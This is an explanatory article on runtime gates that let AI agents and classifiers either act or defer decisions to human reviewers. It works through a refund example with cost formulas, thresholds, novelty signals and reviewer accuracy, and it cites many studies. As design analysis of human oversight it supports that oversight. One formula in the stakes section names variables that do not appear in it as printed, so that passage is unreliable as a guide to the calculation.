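# When Automated Systems Should Hand a Decision to a Human: One Confidence Threshold or Several Signals

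## How a runtime gate chooses between acting and asking

A runtime gate is the part of an automated system that decides whether to run each proposed action, block it or pass it to a person. The system might be a classifier that screens loan applications or an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools to do things like send an email, edit a file or move money. Passing the decision to a person is called deferral, and that person is the reviewer. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined let a person approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs.

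The idea is far older than agents and comes from machines that read print. C. K. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated reading a badly printed letter as a statistical decision problem. Chow's system had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection, so it could decline to name a letter, which researchers now call the reject option. A designer could weight each kind of outcome and minimize the expected loss, or minimize the error rate at a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography page *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to bring rejection into classification. In 1970, Chow published an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections.

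### One refund, from proposal to payment

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this one to explain decision models, which are language models rebuilt to put a probability on each of a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. A shop's agent handles refund requests. Order 1182 arrived damaged, and the agent has two photos. It can refund (probability 0.64), replace (0.21), escalate (0.11) or ask for more information (0.04). The agent proposes a refund because that option has the highest probability. Its confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its own decision is to be right, is 0.64.

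The gate sits between the proposal and the payment system, so it runs before any money moves. It first collects signals, meaning any measurements it can read at that moment. The simplest gate reads only the confidence score, here 0.64. Others also read the size of the payment, whether the user authorised this kind of action, or how unlike the training data the case is. That last measurement addresses a different problem from the confidence score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from its input, from novelty, where the case is too dissimilar to anything in training. The refund case would be ambiguous if two customers sent near-identical photos of a crushed box but one should get a refund and the other a replacement. A claim about a product category the shop launched yesterday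 would be novel.

With a single threshold, the gate then acts if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise defers. At a threshold of 0.90, order 1182 goes to a person.

Rules can use several inputs to decide whether an agent should act or ask. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, defines the gate as a function that takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, and returns allow, prompt or deny. The policy is layered so that a hard safety check can deny a call before the ordinary rules apply. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) defines seven results, including requiring a missing document and rolling back an effect that has already occurred.

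The 0.11 score for "escalate" is separate from the gate. If that option had scored highest, the model itself would have picked it, just as it can pick "I don't know" when the list includes that answer. Allahyar and colleagues call this abstention, a behaviour the model learns in training. A system can also use deferral, a rule the application applies afterwards. The shop can change the deferral threshold without retraining the model.

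OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes how the toolkit pauses a run while a reviewer decides. The toolkit records an interruption instead of executing the call, then returns the pending items with a saved state. A person approves or rejects, and the same run resumes from that state. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, the application can store the state in a database if the wait is long. The reviewer can settle some items and leave others pending, or approve a tool for the rest of the run. If the reviewer rejects a call, the model receives a message. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can work on other tasks until the answer arrives.

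When a reviewer doesn't answer, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying them again, using a safe default or aborting gracefully. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means the action does not run if the review times out. For a shop's refunds, a reminder is acceptable because a delay mostly harms goodwill.

The facts can also change during the wait. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that can settle claims under $5,000 on its own but needs a senior person to approve anything larger. The agent approves a payout of $4,800, and before any money leaves, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, so the approval is no longer valid. Saving the exact call and replaying it later doesn't solve this, because the call stays the same when the case changes. They propose storing the facts on which the approval rested and checking,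 immediately before the action takes effect, that none of them has changed. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, this identified 15 approvals that had gone stale and held 14 of the actions in time. The system they compared it with never rechecks anything, by design, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real approvals go stale.

### Before, after, or only on a signal

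Order 1182 reached a person because a number was too low. That is only one way to involve people. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build agents, describe three common patterns:

- Approval before execution, where the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action.
- Review after execution, where the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues.
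- Escalation on a signal, where the agent works alone until something specific stops it, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a confidence score below a threshold.

If the shop asks a person before every refund, that person reads every request. If it pays refunds at once, someone can check the list that evening, which is fine as long as the shop can get the money back. If it asks only when a signal flags a request, the person sees order 1182 and others like it, but not the easy ones.

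Real systems mix these by type of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts actions into tiers by how easily someone can undo them. Searches and calculations run freely. File edits and emails also run, but the user is notified and given a chance to undo them. Deleting data, sending money and publishing require explicit approval. Treating a sent email as recoverable seems generous, and it shows that whoever judges reversibility in advance can get it wrong. Because refunds send money, this scheme would require approval for every refund, even one with a confidence score of 0.99 that a gate using only the score would let through.

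### A person or a stronger model

A hard case can also go to a more capable model. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, chain a small language model, a large one and a human expert. If the small model's confidence is too low, the large model answers the question afresh. If uncertainty is too high, the case goes to the expert. The two hand-overs have separate thresholds because one uses computing time and the other uses an expert's attention. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes a similar arrangement for fraud detection. Transactions that score above 90% as legitimate go through, those between 70% and 90% get further automated checks, and an analyst sees the rest.

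Sending uncertain cases to a larger model does not always improve accuracy much, and can reduce it. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a small model that was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts, while the larger Gemma 4 31B-it, given the same input, was right on 87.5%. The larger model corrected the smaller one on only 37 prompts, so even a perfect rule for choosing which cases to send to it could have added only about three percentage points. For another version of the small model, sending the least confident tenth of cases to the larger model lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. For a version built for PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 80.0%.

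A system may also defer to a person to get permission, which a cascade of models cannot give even if it improves the answer. In the insurance case, the company's rules require a senior person to approve the $7,200 payout, however accurately a stronger model estimates the loss.

### Four measures, and what a threshold does to them

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests. The agent has a 0.98 chance of deciding correctly on 700 of them, 0.85 on 200, and 0.60 on 100. A review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $50. The example assumes, optimistically, that the reviewer is always right. It also assumes that the agent's confidence score equals its true chance of being right, so decisions scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. Real scores often lack this property, which is called calibration.

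With no gate, the agent makes 14 mistakes on the easy requests, 30 on the middling ones and 40 on the hard ones, 84 in all. These are expected numbers, and a real batch would vary around them. With a threshold of 0.90 the agent decides the 700 easy requests and defers the other 300. Two measures describe the result from the side of the cases that the agent handled:

- Coverage is the number of cases the system decides by itself, divided by all cases. In the example it is 700 / 1,000, or 70%.
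- Selective risk is the number of wrong decisions among those cases, divided by the number of those cases. In the example it is 14 / 700, or 2%.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines selective risk more generally, as the average loss over the cases the system answers, so a serious mistake can count for more than a minor one.

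Work on harmful actions usually measures a gate's errors separately for harmful and harmless actions. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or defers. If a wrong refund decision counts as harmful, the 1,000 requests contain 84 harmful actions and 916 harmless ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, the gate lets through 14 of the 84 harmful actions, a miss rate of 16.7%. It also defers 230 of the 916 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 25.1%.

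| Threshold | Coverage | Mistakes let through | Selective risk | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 84 | 8.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 44 | 4.9% | 52.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 16.7% | 25.1% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0 | undefined | 0% | 100% |

Raising the threshold lowers the miss rate and pays for it in coverage and false alarms. No row wins on every column, and which one suits the shop depends on the $5 and the $50. (Small adjustments may do nothing at all. Any threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.98 gives the 0.90 row, because no request scores in between.)

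In the 0.90 row, one automatic decision in fifty is wrong, and one mistake in six gets past the gate. Both figures count the same 14 mistakes, the first as a share of all automatic decisions and the second as a share of all mistakes, so quoting either one alone can easily mislead.

A system that acts only when its confidence is high can still make many errors. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tested a classifier that recognises activities in first-person recordings and was wrong 36.5% of the time. When it acted on only its most confident 10% of cases, the error rate was still 19.9%. How much a threshold helps depends on how well the confidence score separates right decisions from wrong ones, which accuracy alone does not measure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which the agent reads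 a patient's record and answers a question about the patient's care. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The paper therefore evaluates an agent and its review rule as one system.

### Three positions

People who build and study gates disagree about what the rule should look like. Some keep a single confidence score and focus on choosing the threshold, as in the robot study by Gaus and colleagues. Others favor several signals but disagree about how to combine them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) compares a weighted score, which adds the signals into one number, with a veto rule, under which any one failed check stops the action. Still others argue that systems ask people too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto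 mode* describes users of its coding agent who stop paying attention to what they approve, and according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether decisions scored at 0.98 are right 98 times in 100, even on unfamiliar cases, and whether a reviewer still reads the two-hundredth prompt of the day. It is also partly about design, specifically whether high confidence should be allowed to make up for a missing authorisation, or whether the action should be stopped regardless of the score. Evaluating any of the three positions requires counting the harmful actions that each kind of gate stops and the harmless ones that it delays.

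## The case for a single confidence threshold

Acting automatically risks a mistake, and asking a person costs a review. The case for a single threshold starts by comparing those two costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed decision is right, E the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, because a mistake happens with probability 1 − p. A review costs R whatever p is, if the reviewer always finds the right answer. Acting is therefore cheaper when

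(1 − p) × E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R / E.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the right-hand side is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when p is calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a $5 review and a $50 mistake give the same threshold as a $500 review and a $5,000 mistake.

For the shop's refunds the threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. The comparison for each group of requests looks like this:

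| Requests | Chance of being right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 0.98 | $1.00 | $5 |
| 200 middling | 0.85 | $7.50 | $5 |
| 100 hard | 0.60 | $20.00 | $5 |

Acting on all 1,000 requests leads to 84 mistakes and costs $4,200. Reviewing all of them costs $5,000. With the threshold at 0.90, the 14 remaining mistakes cost $700 and the 300 reviews cost $1,500, a total of $2,200. Order 1182, with its score of 0.64, has an expected error cost of $18, so paying $5 for someone to look at the photos is worthwhile.

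Most of the saving comes from the hard requests. Reviewing those 100 lowers the total from $4,200 to $2,700, and reviewing the 200 middling ones lowers it by only another $500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this pattern is general. When reviews are limited, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving, and each extra review saves no more than the one before. A shop with staff for only 100 reviews can keep the same rule and lower the threshold to 0.80.

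The derivation also limits what other signals can add. If p already reflects everything the gate can observe, then a blurred photo or an unfamiliar product has already lowered it, and a separate novelty signal can't improve the decision, because the comparison uses only p, E and R. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that p reflects everything observable. The system can be right on 98% of the requests scored at 0.98 but far less often on a small group of them, such as claims about a new product line. A second signal could identify that group. A defender of the single threshold has to argue that such groups are rare, or that improving the score is a better remedy than adding a signal.

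### Relaxing the assumptions

The derivation assumes a calibrated p, fixed costs and a reliable reviewer. If the agent is overconfident by 0.10, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.80. The agent then handles the middling refunds without review, and the shop's total cost rises from $2,200 to $2,700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction, since an underconfident agent asks for review too often.

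A shop can depend less on calibration if it has past cases with known answers. Gaus and colleagues describe the method in their study of robots. For each candidate threshold, compute

error cost × selective risk × coverage + deferral cost × (1 − coverage)

and pick the threshold with the lowest result. For refunds at 0.90 this gives 50 × 0.02 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.30 = $2.20 per request, which matches the $2,200 above. With this method the scores only have to put requests in roughly the right order. Whether a score of 0.90 really means 90% no longer matters, as long as future requests resemble the past ones.

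The cost of a mistake can depend on its direction. If wrongly paying a refund costs $50 but wrongly refusing one costs $200 in lost business, the formula gives a threshold of 0.90 for payments and 0.975 for refusals. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* points out that one threshold for both cannot account for this difference. The system can instead keep the single score and use two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses how the best pair depends on the spread of scores and the performance target. Costs that vary between requests, such as a $20 refund and a $2,000 one, are a harder problem and a large part of the argument for using more signals.

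Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds r, the probability that a case is still wrong after review, and the threshold becomes 1 − r − R / E. The system should therefore send fewer cases to less reliable reviewers. If the shop's reviewers leave 8% of cases wrong, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The middling refunds should then go through automatically, because a review costs $9 on average ($5 for the reviewer's time and $4 for the remaining mistakes) while acting costs $7.50. Keeping the old threshold would cost $3,400 instead of $3,100.

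### The threshold matters more than the estimator

There are many ways to compute a confidence score, and some need far more computation than others. Gaus and colleagues tested whether the choice makes any difference once a threshold turns the score into a decision to act or defer. They used three datasets of people doing everyday activities:

- EGO4D, first-person recordings with 7 activities, on which their classifier was right 63.5% of the time.
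- iAssist, motion and gaze data from wearable sensors with 8 activities, at 96.5%.
- GTEA, recordings with gaze data and 20 activities, at about 46%.

The study compared seven estimators of uncertainty. Four are simple formulas applied to the classifier's output probabilities, such as the difference between the two highest. Two run the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how uncertain or variable the answers are. The seventh combines three separately trained classifiers.

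Because the estimators use different scales, Gaus and colleagues set each one's threshold so that the robot acted on the same share of cases. The estimators then led to almost the same decisions. On EGO4D, each of the other six matched entropy, one of the simple formulas, on whether to act or defer in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. Replacing entropy with another simple formula changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Moving the threshold had a much larger effect, and acting on only the most confident tenth of cases nearly halved the error rate.

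The same pattern appeared in a simulation where a robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. Gaus and colleagues used simple arithmetic to assign each EGO4D activity to one of the three moves, so misreading an activity could send the robot the wrong way. Deferred cases went to a cautious automatic manoeuvre with a fixed cost, not to a person. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73 units. When they held autonomy at about 40% and switched between four estimators, the collision rates barely changed. The assignment of activities to moves was arbitrary, so these rates don't describe any real robot, but it was the same for every estimator, which makes the comparison between them fair. Collisions and costs rose substantially when the fallback was changed so that the robot drove straight on in deferred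 cases instead of waiting.

A classifier also has to be reasonably accurate before its confidence is useful. Gaus and colleagues retrained on between 5% and 70% of the data to find the accuracy at which confidence began to rank errors consistently across training runs. It was around 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist, so there is no universal minimum. Exceeding the minimum doesn't guarantee that confidence will help. The full GTEA classifier was well above its 33% minimum, yet when half of the video frames were missing, its error rate was 56.0% with or without the gate.

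Their least encouraging result concerns new categories. They hid a fifth of the activities during training, then measured how well uncertainty scores separated those activities from familiar ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a random example of a hidden activity gets a higher uncertainty score than a random example of a familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D. The EGO4D classifier was more confident about activities it had never seen (73.8% on average) than about familiar ones (66.3%), probably because the new activities looked like known ones. Hiding only the rarest activities raised the EGO4D figure to 0.67. A confidence threshold would therefore have let through many of the cases where the correct label was not among the classifier's options, and Gaus and colleagues recommend a separate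 detector where new categories are likely.

### Confidence gates in agents

Several tests from 2026 apply the same kind of gate to agents. In most of them, a deferred decision goes to a stronger model, which is much easier to arrange in an experiment than a human reviewer. These tests can show whether the score picks out the right cases, but not whether a person would handle them well.

The natural baseline for a confidence threshold is to defer the same number of cases at random. If the threshold does no better than that, any improvement comes from the stronger model and the confidence score contributes nothing.

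*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AnyS1, in which a small model makes an agent's routine choices and a larger model takes over when confidence is low. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the small model made about half of the choices. It disagreed with the larger model on 3.8 of every 100 decisions, compared with 16.0 when the same number of choices went to it at random. The success rate was 95.5% with this confidence gate and 96.3% when the larger model made every choice, but it fell to 40.3% without the gate, because one wrong choice in a long search can ruin everything after it. On customer-service tasks, however, the small model did equally well with and without the gate.

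The best threshold also differed between tasks. A value of 0.918, which Li and colleagues had set on unrelated tasks, let the small model make only 40% of the customer-service choices, though all of those matched the larger model's. On an online shopping test, the same value let the small model make 55% of the choices, but only 80% of those matched. About 20 practice runs per task were enough to find a better value. A system that uses a single threshold should therefore set it separately for each kind of task.

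*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tests an agent, REFLEX, in which Jev, a commercial decision model, chooses the next step. REFLEX calls a stronger language model when Jev's confidence is below 0.5 or the step requires writing. On 100 simulated tasks, REFLEX succeeded 95% of the time, against 88% for the strong model alone, and made 72.7% fewer calls to the strong model. Jev made 251 decisions by itself, of which 250 were valid. Escalating decisions by confidence also worked better than escalating them at random. Averaged over levels of coverage, the error rate among the decisions left to Jev was 0.019 when escalating by confidence, against 0.145 at random.

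Raising the threshold to 0.95 doubled the calls to the strong model and lowered success to 88%. Part of that drop may be noise, since the strong model's result changed by three points when Wu and Lim repeated a run. Still, deferring more often is safer only if whoever receives the case handles it better than the system that deferred it.

REFLEX was much weaker at deciding whether to act at all. On an outside benchmark of tool use, Jev picked the right function 98.4% of the time but correctly judged whether any function was needed only 52.0% of the time. Its average confidence in the calls it shouldn't have made was 0.778, so even a threshold of 0.7 would let some of them through. This weakness matters because a runtime gate has to decide whether an action should go ahead. On a set of 60 multi-turn customer-service tasks, REFLEX succeeded 85.0% of the time at about 6 cents a task. A cheap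 language model that decided when to call the strong one succeeded 91.7% of the time at about 4 cents a task, though with so few tasks the difference in success could be due to chance.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) had fast decision models choose commands in the video game Doom and passed their least confident 30% of choices to a slower reasoning model. A choice counted as right if it matched a rule-based labeller. Deferring by confidence raised accuracy from 56% to 75% for a model called Laya, 15 points higher than random deferral did. It did no better than random deferral for Kev 9B and Strands Decider, although they were the two most accurate of the models not trained on the game. This was because their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.89 for Laya.

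Even Laya's result is weaker than it looks. Its confidence was high in fights, which it handled well, and low when it should have headed for the exit, which it never did. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence was about as good as chance at identifying wrong answers (0.52). A simple rule that deferred certain kinds of situation might therefore have achieved much of the same benefit. Shuffling the answer options also cut the gain over random deferral from 15 points to 7. When Bailo let the system play in real time, it never reached the exit in 33 games.

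The score's reliability also depends on which part of an agent's output it describes. *ReDAct* (2026), another design that defers to a larger model, can measure uncertainty in the agent's written reasoning or in the action it selects. In a trial of 2,411 steps, with a language model judging which steps were correct, uncertainty about the action predicted bad steps more reliably, and the final design uses only that measure.

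*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a sales assistant that defers some decisions to a person. A model decides whether to commit to a price quote, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to involve a manager. Liu and Du set its confidence thresholds on earlier cases, choosing the lowest values at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. Of 1,512 new decisions, 38.0% went through automatically and 19.5% went to a salesperson. The remaining 42.5% broke a fixed pricing rule and went straight to a manager, whatever the model's confidence. The automatic decisions about committing were wrong 10.6% of the time, just above the 10% target.

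Following the pricing rules alone was exactly as accurate on those automatic decisions. Fewer of the model's commitments later became too unprofitable (15 against 26), but it also made 90 unnecessary referrals to the manager. Among 49 risky quotes that no pricing rule covered, the assistant referred 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson and missed 15. The quotes were simulated, and Liu and Du did not measure how long people spent on them, so the test is better evidence for the method of setting a threshold than for any claim about reviewers.

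### When confidence is enough

These mixed results fit a theory that predates them. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for passing a case from one classifier to another. In the terms of the refund example, the agent should defer when

P(reviewer is right) − P(agent is right) > R / E.

The rule depends on the probability that the agent is right and the probability that the reviewer is right, and a confidence score estimates only the first. That is enough if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. Setting the reviewer's accuracy to 1 − r gives the threshold 1 − r − R / E from above, which becomes Chow's rule from 1970 when the reviewer is perfect. More generally, confidence is enough whenever the reviewer's improvement over the agent increases as the agent's confidence falls.

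Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where the two orders come apart:

- The reviewer is a specialist. If the shop's reviewer knows electronics but guesses about furniture, a doubtful furniture claim costs $5 to review and gains almost nothing.
- Nobody can tell. If the photos could show damage in transit or damage by the customer, the agent's confidence is rightly low, but a person looking at the same photos does no better.
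- The cases have changed since training, so the agent's confidence no longer matches its accuracy, or the reviewer copes with the new cases much better than the agent.

An experiment with image classifiers demonstrated the specialist problem. A small general model could pass pictures to a larger one trained on every dog picture and a varying share of the others. When the larger model had been trained on all the other pictures too, using its confidence as well as the small model's helped little. When it had been trained on only 2% or 4% of them, deferring by the small model's confidence alone sent it pictures it could not recognise, and a rule that used both models' confidence did significantly better.

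That rule isn't practical because it requires running the larger model on everything. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output, when the larger model would do better. The network beat plain confidence in all three problem situations and added little elsewhere. In one test it fitted its training data so closely that it failed on new pictures.

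Later work measures how much performance a system loses by relying on confidence alone. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combined signals from inside the small model with an estimate of the larger model's confidence and cut the number of deferred cases by up to 42.5%. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found a smaller difference with language models. It compared scores computed directly from the model's word probabilities with scores trained to predict the benefit of deferring, using five benchmarks. The best trained score did better on three benchmarks, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and worse on the other two.

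Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a confidence score gains over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. For two models it is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and the large model. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence predicts its own success, and AUROC₂ how well that same confidence predicts the large model's success. Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time with an AUROC₁ of 0.8, and the large one is right 85% of the time. If AUROC₂ is 0.6, the average gain is about 5 percentage points. If it is 0.9, the gain is about 1 point, because the small model is unsure about exactly the cases that the large one also gets wrong.

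In simulations, Bouchard held AUROC₁ at 0.9 and made the score depend increasingly on difficulty that the models shared. On one set of factual questions, the gain fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, worse than deferring at random. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. A score can predict the agent's mistakes very well and still waste the reviewer's time if people find the same cases hard, so an organization should check how often reviews correct something.

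*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold always lowers the error rate among automatic decisions if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. When the uncertainty came from missing data, as with new users of a film recommendation service, this condition nearly held. When tastes had changed over time, a score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as a random score did. Scores that used recent behaviour did better but still violated it once or twice. Anyone with a few hundred labelled cases can check this condition before using a threshold.

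### One number to tune, audit and explain

The alternative to a written threshold is often to let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on this. They gave each model a task, such as predicting whether a loan would be approved, along with a hint about how accurate a prediction would be, and asked whether to implement its answer or escalate to a human. (The human existed only in the prompt.) They then fitted a line to the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that, by the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even if they were always right.

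Telling the models how much worse a mistake was than an escalation helped only partly. When a mistake counted four times as much, the right threshold was 75% confidence. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice that threshold implies 63.9% of the time, or 78.8% with extended reasoning, and GPT-5-mini did so 87.1% of the time. Further training raised Qwen to nearly 100% by teaching it to write out the multiplication. An explicit threshold makes the same comparison in one line of code. The hard part is knowing p, the probability that the model is right. Without the hint about accuracy, the trained model made up a value for p, and its score fell to about 84%.

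A single threshold is also hard to overfit. Liu and Du still met their targets on new quotes because they had fitted only a few numbers to the earlier ones. More flexible rules can overfit, as the small network of Jitkrittum and colleagues did. Bouchard found the same problem with chains of three or more models. These looked at least as good as pairs on the data used to choose them, but in 118 of 135 comparisons they were no more accurate on new questions.

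For an audit, the shop needs to log each request's score, the threshold used and the correct answer once it is known. An auditor can then compute what any other threshold would have cost on the same requests. If the error rate among automatic refunds rises above the expected 2%, the shop can raise the threshold the same day. The shop can also explain order 1182 to the customer in one sentence: the system was 64% confident, and refunds are automatic only at 90% or above. The manager can explain the 90% too, because it is calculated from the $5 cost of a review and the $50 cost of a mistake. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which gives a threshold of 80% if the cost of a review rises to $10.

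## The case for combining several signals

The main argument for combining several signals is that whether a system should act depends on more than how likely its decision is to be right. It also depends on how serious a mistake would be, whether the case resembles the training data, how well a human reviewer would do, and whether the user authorised the action. Two refund requests can both have a confidence score of 0.98 and differ on all four of these factors, but a threshold on the score alone treats them the same.

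### Stakes and reversibility

The shop's threshold of 0.90 assumed that every mistake costs $50. Suppose 20 of the 700 easy requests are for expensive cameras, and a wrong decision on one of those costs $2,000. The agent is as accurate on cameras as on the other easy requests, so the camera requests also score 0.98. For a camera, the formula 1 − R / E gives a threshold of 1 − 5 / 2,000 = 0.9975, so all 20 should go to a reviewer. Letting the agent decide them costs an expected 20 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $800, while reviewing them costs $100.

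A gate that uses only the score can't separate the 20 camera requests from the 680 cheaper ones with the same score, so it has to act on all 700 or defer them all.

| Gate | Reviews | Expected cost of mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.90 | 300 | $1,480 | $2,980 |
| One threshold at 0.99 | 1,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Threshold based on the cost of each request | 320 | $680 | $2,280 |

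The $700 saving comes from reading the item's price, which the payment system already has.

Reversibility also changes E. If the shop can recover its money at no cost after nine in ten wrong camera payments, a mistake costs $200 on average. The threshold falls to 0.975, and the agent should pay without asking. A gate based on the price but not the chance of recovery would spend $100 on reviews to avoid $80 of losses.

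Someone who prefers a single threshold can reply that E was in the formula from the start, so this is still one score and one cut-off, calculated for each request. That seems mathematically right to me, but the gate now requires E as well as confidence. It may also have to estimate E, because an action such as deleting a folder has no set price, unlike a refund. Underestimating a $2,000 loss by a factor of ten lowers the threshold from 0.9975 to 0.975, which is enough to let all 20 cameras through.

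The right cut-off can also move while an agent is working. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small language model that can hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer. Comparing an immediate hand-over with finishing the answer, the small model should hand over when its chance of success is below

1 − r − R / E + (remaining steps × cost per step) / E.

where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. If q is 0.95, γ is $5 and L is $50, the threshold near the end of the answer is 0.85. If the remaining steps would cost another $2.50, it is 0.90. Money already spent makes no difference.

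### Unfamiliar cases

A classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the answers it was trained on, even when none of them is correct. In a robot study by Gaus and colleagues, for example, a classifier was more confident about activities it had never seen than about familiar ones.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) explains why no confidence threshold can, in general, catch inputs of a kind missing from the training data. Suppose a classifier was trained to recognise four kinds of damage, but a fifth kind exists. Photo A has a 10% chance of showing the fifth kind, and photo B has a 90% chance. In each photo, the remaining probability is split equally among the four known kinds. The classifier gives each known kind 25% for both photos, so any threshold that sends B to a human also sends A.

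The best rule in theory uses two scores. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, assume that a gate receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It must accept some minimum share of the familiar ones, and it pays both for mistakes on those and for unfamiliar inputs that it lets through. They prove that the best gate defers when

(1 − p) + w × g

is above a fixed limit. Here p is the probability of being right if the case is familiar. The novelty ratio g compares how likely the input is among unfamiliar data with how likely it is among familiar data. The weight w grows with the cost of letting an unfamiliar input through. Narasimhan and colleagues had derived a rule of the same form under a limit on the total number of deferrals.

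To see what the rule does, set w to 0.02 and the limit to 0.10:

| Novelty ratio g | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| above 5 | no score is high enough |

A refund request with a score of 0.98 goes through if it is for a familiar kettle, but goes to a person if it is for a product category that the shop launched yesterday, where g is 10. A defender of the single threshold could apply it to the sum, which is a single number, but p alone is not enough to compute that sum.

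Estimating g is the hard part, because it depends on data the designer hasn't seen. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the unfamiliar data, no method is guaranteed to learn a near-optimal gate from familiar examples alone, however many there are. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs, which a company can collect by recording what its live system receives. The method trains a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the training data and derives g from the result. On image datasets, it did better than existing novelty detectors. A shop could do the same with its first weeks of live requests, though these would reveal little about kinds of request that arrive only later.

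### The reviewer's accuracy

Suppose the reviewer who knows electronics but not furniture is right on 98% of electronics claims and 60% of furniture claims, and the agent's confidence is 0.70 on both a headphones claim and a sofa claim. Acting on either claim has an expected cost of $15. Reviewing the headphones claim costs $6 ($5 for the reviewer's time and $1 for the remaining risk), while reviewing the sofa claim costs $25. The agent should defer the headphones claim and decide the sofa claim itself, although its confidence is the same for both.

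Research on training systems to make this distinction is called learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a skin cancer detection model that is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. An ordinary reject option would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence.

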